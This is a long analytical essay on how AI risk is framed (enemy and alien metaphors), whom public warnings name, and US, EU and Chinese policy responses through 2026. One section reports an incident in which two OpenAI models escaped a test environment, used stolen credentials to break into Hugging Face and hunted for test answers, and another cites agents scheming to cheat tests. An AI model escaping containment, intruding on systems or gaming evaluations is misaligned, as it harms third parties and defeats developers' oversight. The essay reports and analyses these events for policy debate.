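In a 2017 experiment, the psychologists Stephen Flusberg, Paul Thibodeau and Teenie Matlock isolated the effect of describing a hazard as an enemy, which neither the "truth" evaluations nor the ozone case does. The hazard was climate change, a danger that people produce themselves. According to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*, they gave 3,000 Americans a short fictional news article about it. Some read about a "war against" climate change, others read an otherwise identical text about a "race against" it, and a third group read about the "issue" of climate change.

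People who read about a war saw more urgency and more risk than those who read about a race, and were more willing to change their behaviour to save energy. Those who read the plain version mostly fell in between, so war had a smaller advantage over plain wording than over the race. The plain version is the better comparison for the alien image because a race can also suggest an opponent. Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz say the race frame presents climate change as "an adversary to triumph over".

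Purchase College's *Framing the Argument for Climate Change* reports that people who read an article describing American efforts to cut emissions as a war agreed more with the evidence that warming is real and caused by humans. This counts against the idea that calling a hazard an enemy must make people forget where it comes from. But the article's subject, unlike an alien invasion, already implied that people cause the problem and can do something about it.

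Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau later argued in *War metaphors in public discourse* (2018) that the effects of such language can be good or bad, depending on the context. For climate change, "caused by humans" is a fairly complete answer to who is responsible, since nearly everyone burns fuel or buys things made by burning it. For AI, the same answer would leave out most of what a regulator needs to know, because very few people can train a frontier model and those who can work for identifiable companies.

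## What public warnings and governments have said and done since 2023

The best-known warnings about AI are public and mostly short, so it is easy to check whether they name the companies that build AI, but harder to tell what the warnings have achieved. Governments and voters have acted on AI several times since 2023, and their stated reasons include rogue machines, Chinese competition and electricity prices.

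### Whom the warnings name

In March 2023, Russell signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. That May, leading scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement on extinction from AI, published in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, set out its reasons in *The Problem* (2024). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025 and has more than 71,000 signatures. In July 2026, employees of four AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement described in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

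| Text | Who creates the danger | Who should act | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI labs in a race | The labs or, failing that, governments | A halt of at least six months to training models more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nobody named | Nobody named | Make the risk a global priority |
| *The Problem*, December 2024 | Leading AI companies and research labs | Governments | An aggressive policy response |
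| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Leading AI companies, in the introduction only | Nobody named | A prohibition until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | AI systems that design their successors, at companies close to automating research | The US government | Support for international work on ways to slow development |

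The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay is the most frightening of these texts and also among the clearest about who is responsible. It opens with the goals of the leading AI companies, and the institute considers human extinction the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. The institute's researchers also argue that governments can still prevent the catastrophe, whereas Russell's alien email offers no remedy.

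The pause letter presents AI as an external threat and also criticizes the people in charge of developing it. Its signatories ask whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which could almost describe an invasion. They also object to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and call for new regulators, independent audits, tracking of large computing facilities and liability for harm. Harari, Harris and Raskin, who wrote in the same year that we had summoned an alien intelligence, all signed the letter.

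The extinction statement is a much better target for critics. It reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and doesn't name who causes the risk or who should reduce it. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, urges "the AI industry and governments around the world" to confront the danger, and recalls that countries have cooperated to make nuclear war less likely. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the sentence. Professors at Chinese universities also signed it, while Meta's leaders did not. Leaving out the companies probably made it easier for rivals to sign together, which slightly supports the cooperation claim, though signing did not oblige them to do anything.

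The superintelligence statement addresses its demand to nobody, but Fortune (2025) reported it as a call on leading labs, including Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to halt their pursuit of the technology. The signatories encouraged this reading. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, attacking the path that "AI corporations are taking". Russell uses the companies' own warnings as a reason to regulate them, describing the prohibition as a request for proper safeguards, given that the developers themselves see "a significant chance" that their technology will wipe out humanity.

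"Pacing the Frontier" mentions the companies but contains no demands on them for now. Its signatories want Washington to support the tools that a slowdown would require, because no lab can realistically slow down alone. OpenAI's Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi notes with approval that OpenAI and Anthropic have since endorsed the statement.

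### The case that alarm serves the companies

Critics think that alarm about AI can strengthen the companies even when a warning names them. People who believe in an overpowering machine will want protection from it, and only its builders seem to understand it. O'Sullivan writes that executives who warn of catastrophe become "indispensable intermediaries between civilization and its potential destroyer", a role that in his account requires vast investment, little regulation and concentrated power. He adds that routine regulation begins to look trivial compared with preventing extinction. Alarm can have these effects even if the executives believe their own warnings.

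Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, concentrate on how a guess that superintelligence might arrive becomes an assumption that it will. People then debate how to give it human values instead of debating which systems they want, who should develop them and under what constraints. Müller and Spielkamp also point out that a company loses nothing by warning about extinction. If AI stays under control, the profits continue, and if it doesn't, everyone will be dead and the profits won't matter. They take long-term risks seriously but object to letting those risks override everything else.

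The *Nature* editorial of June 2023 extends the argument to governments. In an extract that the AI Now Institute reposted, the editors warn that "the spectre of AI as an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations" to benefit from it and control it. In their view, this attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. The same worry applies to the alien comparison, since a government told that a superior intelligence is coming may try to befriend it before other governments do.

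Academic writing gives the critics some support. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered the power of large technology companies. But they searched only two scholarly databases, which leaves out the open letters and legislative bills where people usually make demands on companies, so the review is stronger evidence about academic work than about what the public hears.

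Events in 2026 also fit parts of the argument. On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws asked the leading labs to negotiate a joint framework for pacing their work. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they argued that the labs have "the technical expertise and the moral responsibility" to act, and that AI will probably outpace governments. They insisted on independent verification and said the framework would not replace government action, but they were still asking the companies to write their own restrictions.

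Companies have also used the argument about national rivals. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic's Amodei, in a statement on models that anyone can download, stressed the risk that authoritarian governments would build more powerful AI than the United States. Within days of making that argument, Amodei also warned about the technology itself by signing "Pacing the Frontier".

### Warnings as grounds for regulation

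People who defend the warnings reply that campaigners and legislators use them to demand limits on the companies. The critics' own examples support this. Bareis and colleagues complain of the "alarmist" tone of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but they also report that it would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable. O'Sullivan objects that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its strongest obligations on the makers of the largest models. Those obligations bound developers until President Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, though someone who worries about warehouse surveillance may reasonably regret the order's emphasis.

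Müller and Spielkamp's point about profits holds for a warning that comes with no demand, but not for a prohibition on superintelligence, which would deprive several companies of the product they say they are building. Companies also seem to regard some proposed rules as expensive. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accuses technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. This supports the critics' suspicion of the companies' motives. But if talk of extinction made regulation look trivial, OpenAI would have had fewer audit proposals to fight.

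The editorial's argument about national competition doesn't separate the belief that AI is powerful from the belief that its owners may lose control of it. Only the first is needed to start a race, and in the models described earlier the second is a reason to hold back. The American officials who spoke most about winning in September 2026 did not appear to fear AI. Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were bringing up "things that won't happen" and added that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026).

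Some of the most alarmed writers question the companies directly. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) expects smarter-than-human AI built with current techniques to kill everyone on Earth, and asks, "If the leading AI companies are so worried, why not just stop?" The critics' argument is therefore much stronger against an executive who warns of extinction and offers to manage the risk than against a campaigner who wants that executive's project shut down.

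### An escape or a careless test

In the summer of 2026, journalists and politicians had to describe a real accident in which AI systems did something their developer did not intend. Nolan reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests.

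The descriptions differ in how much they focus on the AI or the company. Axios wrote that "OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment", which makes the agents the subject but still names the company. Bores and colleagues refer to reports of "AI agents scheming on how to cheat tests" and hacking companies without saying whose agents they were, although they blame the labs' rush a few lines later. Newport, who considers superintelligence a fairy tale, calls the company's behaviour negligent. He compares it to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

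Newport is the least afraid of the AI and the most critical of its developer. He also offers a version of the critics' argument that they could use more often. In his account, OpenAI's staff probably told themselves the risk was acceptable because they were working towards something as grand as superintelligence. If so, talk of an extraordinary mind may affect the people building it more than those reading about it.

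### Does the comparison mislead about AI itself?

The researcher Matthew Barnett dislikes the alien comparison because he thinks it is a poor guide to how AI will behave, an objection that has little to do with blame. Aliens would share no history with us, whereas AI systems learn from human writing, speak human languages and reach the public only after people have tested, selected and adjusted them. On this view, the comparison shows that an AI could have dangerous aims, but listeners feel they have also learned how likely that is.

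Barnett also suspects that people pick comparisons to suit their conclusions. Someone who likens training an AI to raising a chimpanzee, which may one day attack its keeper, could just as well have chosen a golden retriever. Barnett would prefer people to argue from detailed claims about AI and rely much less on comparisons of any kind.

Defenders of the alien comparison reply that "alien" mainly conveys that nobody knows what to expect. They consider this safer than a comparison with today's chatbots, which may make people too confident that future systems will be equally friendly, even though developers may train those systems quite differently. They add that most people need a concrete picture to follow an argument. One proposal is to give an audience two competing comparisons and explain where AI lies between them. Barnett answers that many people hear "alien" and picture a film alien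 bent on extermination, which is a very specific expectation. Nobody seems to have tested which of these impressions listeners form.

The dispute is about how dangerous and strange AI is, but Barnett's facts are also relevant to where AI comes from. If people test, select and adjust a system before its release, they can do this work badly, and a regulator can set standards for it. However, Barnett tends to credit the work to humanity in general, which obscures the developers' role almost as much as describing AI as an alien does.

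### Laws that bind developers

Sponsors of the American state laws warn about both rogue AI and reckless companies. Bores and colleagues begin with models that hack and deceive, and warn that digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers can't stop models from "going rogue". They then blame the labs' "rush to build highly capable AI systems before solving problems of alignment and safety", and don't mention a foreign rival.

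California's governor signed the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. This resembles the idea of AI as an external threat, but the law makes the developer answer for it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It imposes similar duties and takes effect in 2027.

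Illinois went further in 2026. Under its SB 315, auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Under a proposed federal bill, licensed auditors would also judge whether the company's precautions are adequate. But the bill would not force a company to follow an auditor's advice, and the article's title suggests its prospects are poor.

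The European Union's AI Act has bound the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. All of them must document their models, and makers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Act lets the European Commission fine them from August 2026. Bareis and colleagues note that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement's warning about AI to the European Parliament in September 2023, while the Act was being negotiated. But the Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, well before the public warnings, and EU governments were already discussing rules for general-purpose AI in 2022.

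### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese researchers began cooperating on AI safety well before their presidents did. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University that has held twelve rounds since 2019 and produced a shared glossary. In March 2024, scientists from both countries met in Beijing and agreed on five "red lines", including one against AI that copies itself autonomously. In the same period, American policy moved away from cooperation. The United States refused to sign a joint declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, and a White House official rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the United Nations that September.

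On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill explicitly about AI as a shared threat. Two Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined by video to discuss runaway AI with Max Tegmark and David Krueger, who work in America. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, takes the panel as an encouraging sign and argues that humanity has no choice but to come together. He illustrates this with two films, *The Wandering Earth* and *Project Hail Mary*, in which the threat comes from a problem with the sun rather than from something a company made. He proposes joint measures of risk, coordination against malicious groups and more academic exchange, none of which would place a direct duty on an American or Chinese developer.

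Two weeks after the panel, Trump said that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had discussed working together on guardrails. By September there was less hope of cooperation. The full headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) adds that each country sees the other as the problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", Axios reported. On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press story *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

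On the morning of the summit in Washington, 24 September, Trump expected no new guardrails. He wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and said that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The two governments nevertheless agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to set up a channel for incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). They also agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

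This is real cooperation between rivals, and it came sooner than Trump's remarks that morning suggested. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) described AI as a risk the two countries share, although they expected competition to continue. But a dialogue and an incident channel place no requirements on the companies. Governments can use such a channel to tell each other that a model has escaped even if they never required anyone to prevent it.

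In November, Trump sounded more open to rules at home. He told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position" to China, which he claimed had none (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). China does restrict AI, and has had rules for public chatbots since August 2023. Ten days after the interview, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, Trump conceded that AI has "some bad elements" but said, "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). Xi called for the technology to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

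The day after that speech, Bessent said in an interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement covers how armies use AI, not what companies may build. President Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in November 2024.

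Over these months Trump became more willing to admit that AI has dangers, but concern about China still limited what he would do about them. Yet fear of a foreign rival doesn't always protect developers. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model after officials judged it similarly capable. These were among the most forceful limits any government had placed on leading developers. The government imposed them with few published rules, under laws written to keep technology from foreigners.

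### A company's proposal and the votes on data centres

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) explains that the limits would change over time, and that a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They thus cited a threat from machines as the reason developers would have to act.

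Pachocki, who had titled his September essay "An Alien Mind", suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model has a perplexity of ten, its prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought that limiting it would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks.

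Two competitors were now discussing a numerical limit that outsiders might one day check, which went further than the extinction statement they had both signed. But neither company had accepted a limit, and no law would hold them to one. The details of a warning matter more than its tone because, if Kaplan is right, a lab could stay within the agreed limit and still build a much more capable model.

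On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

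None of these reasons involves AI being alien or even dangerous. They concern a local nuisance with an identifiable owner, and they united Republicans and Democrats fairly well. However, the votes restrict where and how companies can build, not what kind of model they may train or how they must test it, so a developer can comply with all of them by building somewhere else.

### Why the timing proves little

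The stated reasons and the results can be set side by side.

| Event | Reasons that sponsors or officials gave | Who has to do something |
|---|---|---|
| State AI safety laws | Rogue models and reckless companies | Developers |
| American limits on model releases, 2026 | Export controls and powerful capabilities | Developers |
| US-Chinese dialogue and incident channel | A risk both countries share | The two governments |
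| Agreement on military AI | Human control | Armed forces |
| Trump's rejection of "robust regulation" | Stifled development and, in other remarks, China | Nobody |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Loss of human control | Labs that choose to agree |
| Votes on data centres | Bills, water and pollution | Companies that build data centres |

The table's seven events are too few to conclude that a machine threat leads to duties on developers when its sponsors also blame the companies, and only to talks when they don't. The people involved also chose their stated reasons for an audience. A legislator worried mainly about corporate power may talk about rogue models because they alarm colleagues, and an official who simply dislikes regulation may talk about China.

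The events also came too close together to separate their causes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September 2026, the same day as the state legislators' statement. Pachocki's essay appeared that Sunday. On the Tuesday, Coxon resigned, Bessent ruled out a pause and OpenAI announced a proof of one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Trump and Xi met just over two weeks later. The alien comparison could have led to the dialogue that followed, but the new models, the break-in at Hugging Face and the public quarrel inside the industry are equally plausible causes, and the two presidents had been talking about guardrails since May.

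Rapid progress in AI may also have caused both the warnings and the policies. More capable models frighten the people who build them and, separately, give officials more to worry about. If so, new rules and comparisons of AI to aliens would appear at about the same time even if nobody in government had heard the comparisons. Policy can shape language too, as when the White House and Beijing adopted the term "super intelligence" as part of a diplomatic agreement.

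The timing of California's two AI bills fits three different explanations of why the first failed and the second passed. Senator Scott Wiener sponsored both SB 1047, which would have required tests and imposed liability, and the lighter SB 53, which became law a year after SB 1047 was vetoed. An alarmist tone may have sunk the first bill and a calmer one saved the second. The first bill may instead have shifted the debate so far that publishing a safety plan came to seem a modest request. Or the tone may have made no difference, and the companies fought the second bill less because it would cost them less.
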